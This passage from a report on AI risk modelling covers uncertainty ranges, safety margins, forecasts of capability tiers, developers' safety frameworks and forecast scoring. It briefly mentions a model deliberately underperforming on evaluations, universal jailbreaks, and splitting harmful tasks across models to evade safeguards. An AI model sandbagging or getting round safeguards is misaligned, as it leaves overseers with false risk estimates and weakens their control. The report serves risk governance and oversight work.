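Weak testing is probably the most important shared cause. If evaluators failed to get the best performance out of a model, or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. Adding more scenarios would not average out the error, because it would affect them all in the same direction. Murray and colleagues expect a node for this possibility to matter more than any other parameter. A developer can add this node even if its probability is only a rough guess.

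### False precision and missing scenarios

The evidence does not justify a figure as exact as €210 million. Suppose each of the four quantities has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of its estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for a product of n such quantities extends by a factor of 2^√n in either direction. With four quantities the factor is 4, so the range runs from about €50 million to €840 million. Reporting €210 million without this range would mislead a reader who wants to know whether losses could exceed €500 million.

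More detail does not necessarily help. Ten quantities with the same individual uncertainty would give a factor of about 9.

Some comparisons are more reliable than the totals. An error in the loss per success changes all three columns of the ransomware table by the same proportion, so the new model raises losses by 56% whether the average loss is €1 million or €4 million. A percentage limit is therefore easier to apply than one in euros.

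A sum of scenarios also leaves out any harm the developer did not model. If the modelled scenarios account for only 40% of the harm, a modelled total of €210 million means a full total of €525 million. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current models provide something like a lower bound. Such an estimate can show that a risk is too high or which step of an attack to block first, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable.

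A risk estimate may not even be a lower bound, because developers can also omit things that would reduce it. SaferAI's models, for example, leave out new defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Before calling an estimate a lower bound, a developer should list both the omissions that would raise it and those that would lower it.

### The objection that nobody can list the risks

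A deeper objection is that probabilities make sense only for events we can describe. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast frontier AI with new medicines. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so a regulator mainly has to find out how often a drug causes it. With frontier AI, some of the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has imagined. Widening the range around €210 million does not help, because the range describes uncertainty only about ransomware, not about other kinds of attack.

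People also tend to assume that the future will be no worse than the past, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. A model based on incident data has the same assumption built in.

Developers could still estimate these risks numerically through "dark speculation", a proposed process that repeats in rounds and separates the roles. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams start again. Each round should identify some harms that nobody had imagined before, so that people can at least argue about their probability.

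Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb containing radioactive caesium. The programme specified the street corner in Atlanta, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Insurers could use these details to work out which customers would be affected, which made their losses much easier to estimate than if the scenario had been only "a radiological attack on a city".

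Imagined events can make up a large part of the expected loss. Suppose a developer adds two scenarios to the ransomware estimate, one with a yearly probability of 1% and a loss of €20 billion, and another with 0.1% and €100 billion. These add €200 million and €100 million to the expected loss, raising it from €210 million to €510 million. In a model based only on past incidents, both scenarios would contribute nothing.

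The process can also lower estimates, such as when an underwriter finds that a frightening scenario depends on five unlikely events in a row. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, which makes sense because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it plausible. Detailed scenarios can mislead readers in the same way, since each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing.

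Scenarios can also overlap. Adding up ten scenarios with a probability of 0.5% each gives 5%, which is too high if several of them describe the same attack with different targets. The underwriters should therefore also estimate the probability of the whole category and reconcile the two figures. The process can't show when the list is complete, but if half the scenarios in the latest round involve a mechanism that nobody had thought of before, many others are probably still missing.

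### The case for qualitative estimates

Some risks may be impossible to estimate numerically. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) accept in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that quantitative approaches are not always feasible or appropriate. Loss of control is a good example, because it could not happen before AI existed, so there is no pre-AI rate for a risk model to multiply. A written account of how it could happen, which safeguards would have to fail and what evidence exists for each may be more informative than a probability that nobody can defend. People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat numbers. A board may remember an estimate of "0.3% a year" but forget that the experts' answers differed by a factor of 200.

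People can interpret verbal estimates differently. One manager may understand "moderate" as 1% and another as 20%, and both could approve the same report. Verbal estimates are also hard to prove wrong, because a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model instead predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the developer knows it has to review the model.

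Semi-quantitative estimates are a compromise in which the developer defines each label as a range, such as a yearly probability between 0.1% and 1% for "moderate", and writes down why it chose that range. Each range can cover a factor of ten, which is often as much precision as the evidence supports.

Many risk matrices multiply the levels of likelihood and severity, which can understate the importance of rare catastrophes. Suppose each level of likelihood and each level of severity is ten times the one below. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then has the same expected harm as one with likelihood 3 and severity 3, but multiplying the levels gives scores of 5 and 9. Adding the levels gives 6 in both cases, which is correct for this kind of scale.

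The choice between numbers and words can vary by risk, and even within one scenario. Ransomware has enough data for a full calculation. For a biological attack, a developer might use the uplift trials to calculate the chance that a novice completes the laboratory work, but give only a broad range for how many people would try. Combining the two would produce a range at least as broad, which the developer should report.

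## Acting on the estimate: safety margins, timelines and what developers do in practice

Developers must decide whether to train, release or restrict a model even when the estimate runs from €50 million to €840 million. The Code sets out how signatories should make that decision and requires them to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

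The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's rules on risk acceptance, which fall under Commitment 4. Signatories describe and justify in their safety framework how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For the four risks that they must always consider, they have to use risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

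The framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then most test results are in, so the deadline alone doesn't stop a developer from writing criteria to fit those results. The Code also requires a dated changelog, which would let the AI Office see whether the criteria changed late.

Signatories must judge the overall risk as well as each separate one. Suppose a developer accepts a yearly probability of up to 0.3% for each of four independent kinds of catastrophe. If all four are at the limit, the chance of at least one is about 1.2% a year, which the developer might not have accepted as an overall limit. The August 2025 version of METR's template framework mentions one possible overall limit, a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer can compare a risk model's output with that limit, whether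 or not 10% is sensible.

If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory can't proceed until it has dealt with it. It may have to withhold the model, restrict access, add safeguards or recall a model already on the market, and it must then assess the risk again. The same duty applies if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risk will "soon" become unacceptable, so a forecast can delay a release even when today's risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't define "soon", but a practical reading is "before the developer could have the necessary safeguards working".

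### Setting the safety margin

The judgement must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Examples in the Code | Evidence that could determine its size |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the risk may change | The model's capabilities improve after the assessment | How much earlier models gained from better tools and further training |
| The assessment may be wrong | Evaluators fail to draw out the model's full ability; similar assessments were inaccurate | Differences between first test results and later findings on the same model |
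| Safeguards may not work | People circumvent, disable or subvert them | How long earlier safeguards withstood skilled attackers |

The Code gives no formula for the margin. For a tier with a numerical threshold, a developer could subtract the changes it expects and then allow for random error. Suppose the tier corresponds to a score of 185 on Epoch AI's general index, as in the forecasting example. The developer expects new tools and further training to add 3 points before its next assessment. Its past tests were 2 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the highest score that leaves only a 5% chance of being over the tier is:

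185 − 3 − 2 − (1.645 × 3) ≈ 175

A model that scores 174 would pass with only a point to spare, although it appears to be 11 points below the tier.

The margin for safeguards is easier to express as a loss. In the ransomware calculation, a safeguard against break-ins reduced the expected yearly loss from €210 million to €175 million. If the developer's limit is €180 million, the model seems acceptable, but a 30% chance that attackers get around the safeguard would raise the expected loss to €185.5 million (0.7 × 175 + 0.3 × 210), which is over the limit.

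That 30% should come from attempts to break the safeguard. METR's template asks developers to verify that testers with thousands of hours can't find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for almost any request. By the rule used earlier for events that have not happened, 3,000 hours without a success are compatible with one success per 1,000 hours, so equally skilled attackers could find ten in a total of 10,000 hours. The template also lists weaknesses such testing may not cover. For example, attackers can divide a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and send them to different models, and a developer may ban a user only after the harm is done.

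Developers can also make the margin too large by adding it several times. If experts give cautious estimates, analysts use the top of the experts' range, and managers then lower the threshold, the result may be far more cautious than anyone intended. Reporting the best estimate and the margin separately lets a reviewer see how cautious the decision is.

### Conditions that would end the justification

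In the Model Report, signatories explain why the risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The conditions are most useful if they pass the clairvoyance test for forecasting questions. For the ransomware example, a developer might write:

| Assumption behind the decision | Observation that would end it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model draws in about five new groups | A named tracker lists more than 60 active groups for two months running | Incident data |
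| Attackers can't get past the safeguard | A working bypass circulates for more than a week | Forums, bug bounties |
| Success on test networks reflects success on real ones | A study with active defenders finds twice the estimated success rate | Literature |
| Restricted access keeps the capability from attackers | An open-weight model matches this one on the same tests | Market analysis |

In the last case, the model's marginal risk would fall because attackers could use the open-weight model instead, but the total risk would rise. The developer could no longer rely on the old reasoning, and might relax its safeguards or help defenders prepare.

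The rules give developers some incentive to write vague conditions, because a signatory has to update its Model Report if a listed condition occurs. A specific condition such as "more than 60 active groups" could require an update next month, while a developer could argue indefinitely about whether "a material change in the threat landscape" had happened.

Signatories must also update the report when something else materially undermines the justification. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and new uses of the model. Other examples are research that casts doubt on the evaluations and a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another developer's similar model. For example, a developer that had relied on the first analysis of the laboratory trial with novices would have had reason to reconsider when Rodriguez and colleagues traced some of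 the failures to the models' bad advice.

If the signatory deliberately changes its model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For other triggers, the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time", which could mean a long delay while the model stays on sale. Signatories must also provide an update on their most capable models at least every six months. A signatory can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an accepted reference model. The November 2025 version of METR's template makes this update a full reassessment, with the same exceptions.

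### Estimating when the next tier will arrive

For every risk with tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate is about the developer's own models, so a trend in the best public scores is only a starting point. A developer six months behind the frontier should extrapolate from its own scores. If a developer has stronger unreleased models, it should include them, because the duty covers models it has as well as models it sells.

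The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made jointly with other developers. Signatories must support it with reasons, assumptions and uncertainties, and after release they must make their best efforts to collect monitoring data that would improve it. A range without a probability meets the Code's format requirement but is hard to use. Given only "between 3 and 18 months", a manager can't tell whether the chance of an arrival in month two is one in ten or one in a thousand.

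METR's template avoids this problem. It has blanks for the probability of exceeding the tier within a chosen number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the tier has been passed. A completed entry for cyber offence, with invented figures, might read:

- **Percentiles:** 4 months (10th), 8 months (50th), 16 months (90th).
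- **Probability within six months:** 30%.
- **Justification:** The next tier is 11 index points away, and scores have been rising by 14 to 28 points a year.
- **Assumptions:** The tier still corresponds to a score of 185, and the developer gets the chips it has ordered.
- **Uncertainties:** AI may speed up research further, or the index may be a poor guide to real attacks.

The 30% follows from the percentiles if the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The uncertainties are as important as the percentiles, because a later reader needs them to tell whether the forecaster made a bad assumption or was unlucky.

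Tiers can become outdated. The template's example of a cyber tier is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR's estimated time horizon for software tasks had reached 12 hours by February 2026, six months after the template appeared. A developer that copied the tier should check whether its models have passed it and, if so, define a higher one.

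Developers also need to review the forecast more often than the rest of the framework. Signatories must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. In the example, a model is more likely than not to reach the tier before the annual review. The Code requires signatories to keep the framework up to date, but a fixed schedule for updating the forecast, such as every three months, would be easier to check.

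### Starting on safeguards early enough

Suppose the safeguards for the next tier take six months to build. The latest safe starting date is the expected crossing date minus six months. With the two growth rates from the forecasting example, this gives:

| Growth of the index | Time until the threshold | Slack before work must start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 9.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 28 points a year | 4.7 months | −1.3 months |

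At the faster rate, the developer is already 1.3 months late. It could still prevent harm by holding the model back for that long or by giving it only to vetted customers, but competitors would be releasing theirs in the meantime.

For the cyber tier, METR's template requires protection against theft by most malicious attackers before the company develops the model, and customer identity checks, monitoring and filters before outsiders get access. The 9.4-month estimate is based on the scores of released models. If the company has such a model internally three months before release, the theft protection has to be ready in 6.4 months, and the slack falls from 3.4 months to less than two weeks.

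The full distribution is a better basis for planning than a single date. With the estimates of 4, 8 and 16 months above, a developer that planned on the median would wait two months before starting and have a 50% chance of being late. Starting today would reduce that chance to 30%. To reduce it to 10%, the developer would have needed to start two months ago.

The best target depends on what it costs to be early or late. If each month early costs *a* and each month late costs *b*, the expected cost is lowest when the safeguards are ready at a date r for which:

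probability that the tier arrives before r = a / (a + b)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the right-hand side is 1/10, so the developer should aim for the 10th percentile. Planning on the median is right only if being late and being early are equally bad, which is clearly not the case for safeguards against mass-casualty attacks. The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to how early or late the developer is, but it shows why the early end of the forecast should usually determine the schedule.

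A developer can also shorten the remaining work by doing part of it early. If two of the six months are for design, it could finish the design now without committing to the rest. That would leave four months of building and raise the slack at the faster growth rate from −1.3 months to 0.7. If the tier arrives later than expected, the developer may have to redo some of the design, but this costs less than running a complete safeguard for a year before anyone needs it.

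### How often to test

Developers can't start on time if they don't notice that a model is getting close to a tier. A common solution is a warning level below the tier. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test. The developer then finds out only at the next test, needs time to run and interpret it, and still has to build the safeguards. To finish in time, it needs:

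test interval ≤ (K − W)/g − d − L

Here K is the tier's threshold, W the warning level, g the growth rate, d the time to run and interpret the tests, and L the time to build the safeguards. Based on the Code's 20 business days for most evaluations, d is about a month. If the warning level is 174, the threshold is 185 and growth is 14 points a year, it takes 9.4 months to go from the warning level to the threshold. Subtracting one month for testing and six for building safeguards leaves at most 2.4 months between tests.

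At 28 points a year, the result is −2.3 months, so even continuous testing would come too late and the developer needs a lower warning level. Testing every two months would require nine months of warning, or 21 points at that rate, which puts the warning level at 164. A developer already at 174 has passed that level and should be building.

Under METR's template, the developer runs lighter, often automated tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training (the further training that follows the main run), and before giving the model new tools or making it available to more teams. At the 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute estimated earlier, a doubling takes about 3.3 months. This is longer than the 2.4-month interval above, so keeping to that interval would require a test at every 1.6-fold increase.

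Within one training run, testing at each doubling of computing power leaves the longest gap at the end. A run that uses computing power at a constant rate for four months reaches half its total after two months, and the next doubling comes only when it finishes. The model is at its most capable during those last two months, so the developer should add a test based on time. The Code permits triggers based on time, computing power, development stage, user access and the model's tools.

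These lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, so they are more likely to underestimate a model. The warning level should be low enough to allow for that, and a surprising result should lead to a full assessment.

### How five developers use outside evidence

Developers' frameworks differ in what outside evidence they use and how it can affect a decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its own.

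| Developer and framework | Outside evidence or forecasts | Link to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Comparison with competitors if marginal risk is part of the argument; expected pace of AI progress | Declared its acceleration threshold met in November 2026 because of expected progress |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Rivals' releases; whether a risk is new compared with existing tools | May lower its requirements after a rival's release |
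| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "Early research"; whether other developers adopt similar protocols | Its own adoption of protocols may depend on others' |
| Meta, version 1.1 (July 2025) | Threat scenarios; whether a model's contribution to a threat is unique | Uniqueness affects whether Meta stops development or only withholds the model |
| xAI (August 2025) | Threat scenarios; expected benefits of release | Benefits may outweigh a worrying benchmark result |

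Much of this evidence concerns competitors, and little of it is numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the twelve developers it studied, including these five, had published probability or severity scores for their risk models. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much new evidence would have to change an estimate to change a decision.

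Three of the developers have acted before they were certain that a model was dangerous. METR notes that Anthropic (Claude Opus 4), OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) each decided that a 2025 model might have reached their biological risk threshold, and added the corresponding safeguards. They were responding to uncertainty about current models, not to a forecast.

METR's template uses those decisions as market evidence. Under the template, any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks counts as having reached the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, indicates otherwise. A developer might now cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, but its inconclusive result with mid-2025 models would be a weak reason to drop safeguards from a much stronger model.

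xAI's framework leaves the most room for judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) observes that it doesn't explicitly define how the company reaches deployment decisions, and that a bad evaluation result may not automatically stop a release. Stelling and colleagues add that a draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

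Cohere, a smaller developer in the same study, excludes the risks from radiological and nuclear weapons and from models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considers the scientific literature on these risks immature. The Code's precautionary recital, by contrast, supports including risks that scientists can't yet fully assess.

Anthropic's current policy handles market evidence more carefully in two ways. First, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of scarce specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Because this baseline is fixed, a series of releases can't gradually make a dangerous capability look normal. Second, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually decide, but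 if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's decision of November 2026 is the clearest public case of a forecast triggering a developer's own rule. Its policy has a threshold for automated research and development, which a developer could reach either with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or through a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably results from automated research.

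For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, compared with both the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

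Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. Doubling the rate of progress is also a stricter condition than doubling researchers' productivity. METR's template has a tier for models that make machine-learning researchers more than twice as fast, and a company could reach that tier well before its progress doubled.

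The company's position changed within about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past; it might soon meet the threshold, but no current model exceeded it |
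| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The reason for using expectations is that much of the evidence arrives late. Suppose Anthropic releases a major model every four months and needs three models to be confident of a steeper trend. It will then confirm a doubling in the rate of progress about a year after the doubling began, when it has already made two years' progress at the old rate. If the safeguards take another six months, they will arrive after three years' worth of such progress. A rule that requires observed acceleration would therefore often apply too late, as Anthropic's admission about the past suggests.

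However, outsiders can't check the expectation. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publishing them. A company could also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress just before a share sale. METR's separate finding that progress had roughly doubled makes the decision more credible, though METR measured past progress and Anthropic based its decision on a forecast.

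What the decision changes is less clear. In its November filing, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and to have internal testers who find more jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants do. Anthropic separates these plans for itself from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

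The decision could have a definite effect on outside review. The policy requires an external reviewer when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The reviewer gets a nearly complete version of the report and can publicly criticise both the reasoning and the redactions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. But the day before the filing, the company wrote in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

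Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The policy doesn't make clear whether any existing model counts as "highly capable" if the company has met a threshold by expectation. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have crossed its most important threshold without triggering mandatory review. It could remove the doubt by having its next risk report reviewed anyway. The policy calls for a report every three to six months, so the next one after the August report is due by February 2027.

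The same definition affects Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is in the lead. The promise applies only if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Market analysis can rarely provide such evidence because rivals keep their strongest models private. Uncertainty about competitors therefore makes a delay less likely, even though uncertainty about a risk is supposed to make a developer more cautious.

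Anthropic may change the policy again. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that the company was considering an update to preserve human control, and that it has no plan for Claude to design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. A forecast would be more useful if the company decided beforehand how to respond to it, because a company that works out its response only after declaring a threshold met has used up part of its lead time.

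### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
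|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. A developer that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where companies can borrow established methods from other industries. It was narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best practices together would score only 39%.

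Several of the developers' weakest areas affect these decisions. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so there is no definite limit to subtract a safety margin from. Almost none described a process for finding kinds of risk not already listed. Many kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, often without saying who would make the final decision.

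Some frameworks became weaker over time. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons for the changes, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from a commitment weakened under pressure. The Code requires a changelog, which should help the AI Office tell the difference.

The scores measure written commitments, not safety. A company with good private practices but a short framework would score badly, while one with detailed thresholds set far too high could score well. The four dimensions have equal weight, and small differences in rank mean little. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which used broader evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Most of the researchers were affiliated with SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, which placed third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their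 reasons for every score.

Anthropic's score of 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which no longer applies. The newer policy adds regular risk reports and external review, which would probably raise the score under the study's criteria. It also turns the strictest safeguards into recommendations that Anthropic doesn't commit to following unilaterally, which would probably lower it.

### What only the AI Office can see

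The public frameworks may be less informative than the versions that signatories give to the AI Office. The Code treats the two audiences very differently:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, including timeline estimates | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Safety margins, reasons for proceeding and conditions that would end the justification | In the Model Report, by the time of release | No specific requirement |
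| Evaluation results and samples | In the Model Report | A high-level description of the assessment's results, if necessary |
| Development plans for the next six months | A high-level description in the Model Report | No specific requirement |

Developers may remove sensitive commercial information from the public summaries, as well as details that would help people defeat safeguards. They can't do this in the versions for the AI Office, where only national security law can justify redacting a Model Report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a signatory that publishes no dates has given the Office a complete set of percentiles or a vague range.

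Even the AI Office may have to wait for the test results it needs to check a developer's reasons for considering a model safe. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late. The signatory must still provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and any changes that affect the wider risk landscape.

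Developers have reasons to keep timelines confidential, since a precise date could reveal a training run to competitors, affect a company's share price, or encourage rivals to hurry. But other people also need time to prepare. If a developer expects that in eight months it will have a model that can break into most company networks, hospitals and software firms would benefit from knowing, because some of their defences will take longer than that to improve.

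Joint estimates could reduce the conflict. The Code already lets signatories use forecasts they produce with other developers. If five companies each gave a neutral body a probability distribution for when they would reach the next cyber tier, the body could publish the combined percentiles without revealing which company expected to reach it first. With only five companies, one company's announcement might still make its own estimate easy to guess, so the body should round the dates to the nearest quarter, which would be precise enough for defenders to plan with.

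## Checking whether the forecasts were right

A developer that forecasts when its models will reach the next tier, or how many ransomware groups will be active in a year, can eventually compare the forecast with what happened. It should keep every forecast as first written, with its date, because people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

### How to score a forecast

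The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The logarithmic score, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

In a survey around the end of 2024, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did raise the rating that year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Later in 2025, *AI and Biological Risk* cited a 65% chance from a forecasting platform for nearly the same event.

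| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.74 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.62 bits |

The platform's better score doesn't show better judgement, because its users had seen several more months of model releases. Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time.

Both scores reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so expects a Brier score of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). Saying 10% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25.

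Checking calibration requires a set of forecasts. If a forecaster says 20% on 50 questions, about 10 of the events should happen, and 18 would suggest the forecasts were too low. With only 10 questions, anywhere from zero to four events would be unsurprising. Good calibration also doesn't prove skill. If a fifth of all the events happen, someone who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

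### Why this barely works for catastrophes

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 1%. Each year in which nothing happens favours the lower forecast, but only by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. For the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1, the number of quiet cases n must satisfy:

(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

That means 331 independent cases in which nothing happens, which would take more than three centuries at one case a year. Even if the 0.1% forecast is correct, there is a 28% chance of at least one event in that time. A single event would favour the 1% forecast by 10 to 1, and cancelling that out would take another 254 cases without an event.

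Smaller disagreements are even harder to settle. When the panel on outbreak risk learned the results of the laboratory trial with novices, its median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would take about 3,000 years without such an outbreak to favor the lower figure over the higher one by 20 to 1.

Earthquake forecasters have a similar problem but far more cases, because they can divide a map into thousands of cells. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulated between 2,000 and 20,000 cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an event. It recommends checking whether the expected data could distinguish the forecasts before looking at the observations. The expected data could not distinguish yearly forecasts of a global catastrophe.

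The choice of score can also hide skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others gets a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves their score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1 overall, and appears better because lower scores are better.

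The logarithmic score gives rare events more weight than the Brier score does. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% raises the average logarithmic penalty by 0.020 bits, about two-thirds as much as forecasting 60% when the true chance is 70%. Under the Brier score, the first error adds less than a hundredth as much as the second. But the logarithmic score is sensitive to mistakes in the record. If an incident database wrongly lists 1% of non-events as events, a true rate of 0.1% will look like 1.1%, and a forecaster who never goes below 1% will score better than one who reports the true rate.

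Looking only at the disasters that happened is also misleading. Suppose an event has a 10% chance each time, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 90%. When the event happens, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.81 and the second 0.01, where lower is better. Over all occasions, the first averages 0.09 and the second 0.73. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that the only remedy is arguably to score all available cases. A developer should therefore be cautious about choosing an adviser on the basis of one famous attack that the person predicted.

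### Scoring intermediate events

A developer can score forecasts of events that come before a catastrophe and happen often enough to be counted. For example, it could forecast the release of an equally capable open-weight model, the number of active ransomware groups and the results of uplift studies.

Suppose a team makes 40 such forecasts a year, gives a range for each, and is 80% sure that each range contains the answer. About 32 ranges should contain it. If only 24 do, the team is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated team would do that badly about once in 340 years. That figure assumes the questions are independent. If half of them depend on how fast AI improves, one surprise could put 20 answers outside their ranges.

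Skill at forecasting intermediate events is also weak evidence about the catastrophe itself. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

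Simulations can test forecasters on rare events directly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) paused simulated cities and asked 24 AI models what would happen next, then replayed each city 1,000 times from the same point to measure the true probabilities. On 940 questions about events with a true chance of 5% or less, the average chance was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Selection partly explains the overestimates, since an imperfect forecaster tends to guess too high on questions picked because their true probability is low. But the more capable models overestimated less.

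The models made the opposite error about how far quantities could grow, setting their upper limits too low. In a strategy game, outcomes at the longest horizon exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same failure in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States. The models used little or no extended reasoning, so stronger settings might do better. Until someone tests that, a developer that uses AI forecasters should check whether their small probabilities are too high and whether their upper limits are too low.

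### Backtesting and comparing risk models

Backtesting means running a risk model on past data and comparing its output with what happened next. For ransomware, a developer could discard all evidence after 2023, estimate each quantity in the model again and forecast 2024. It should compare each quantity with the actual figure separately, because the total can be right if two errors cancel out.

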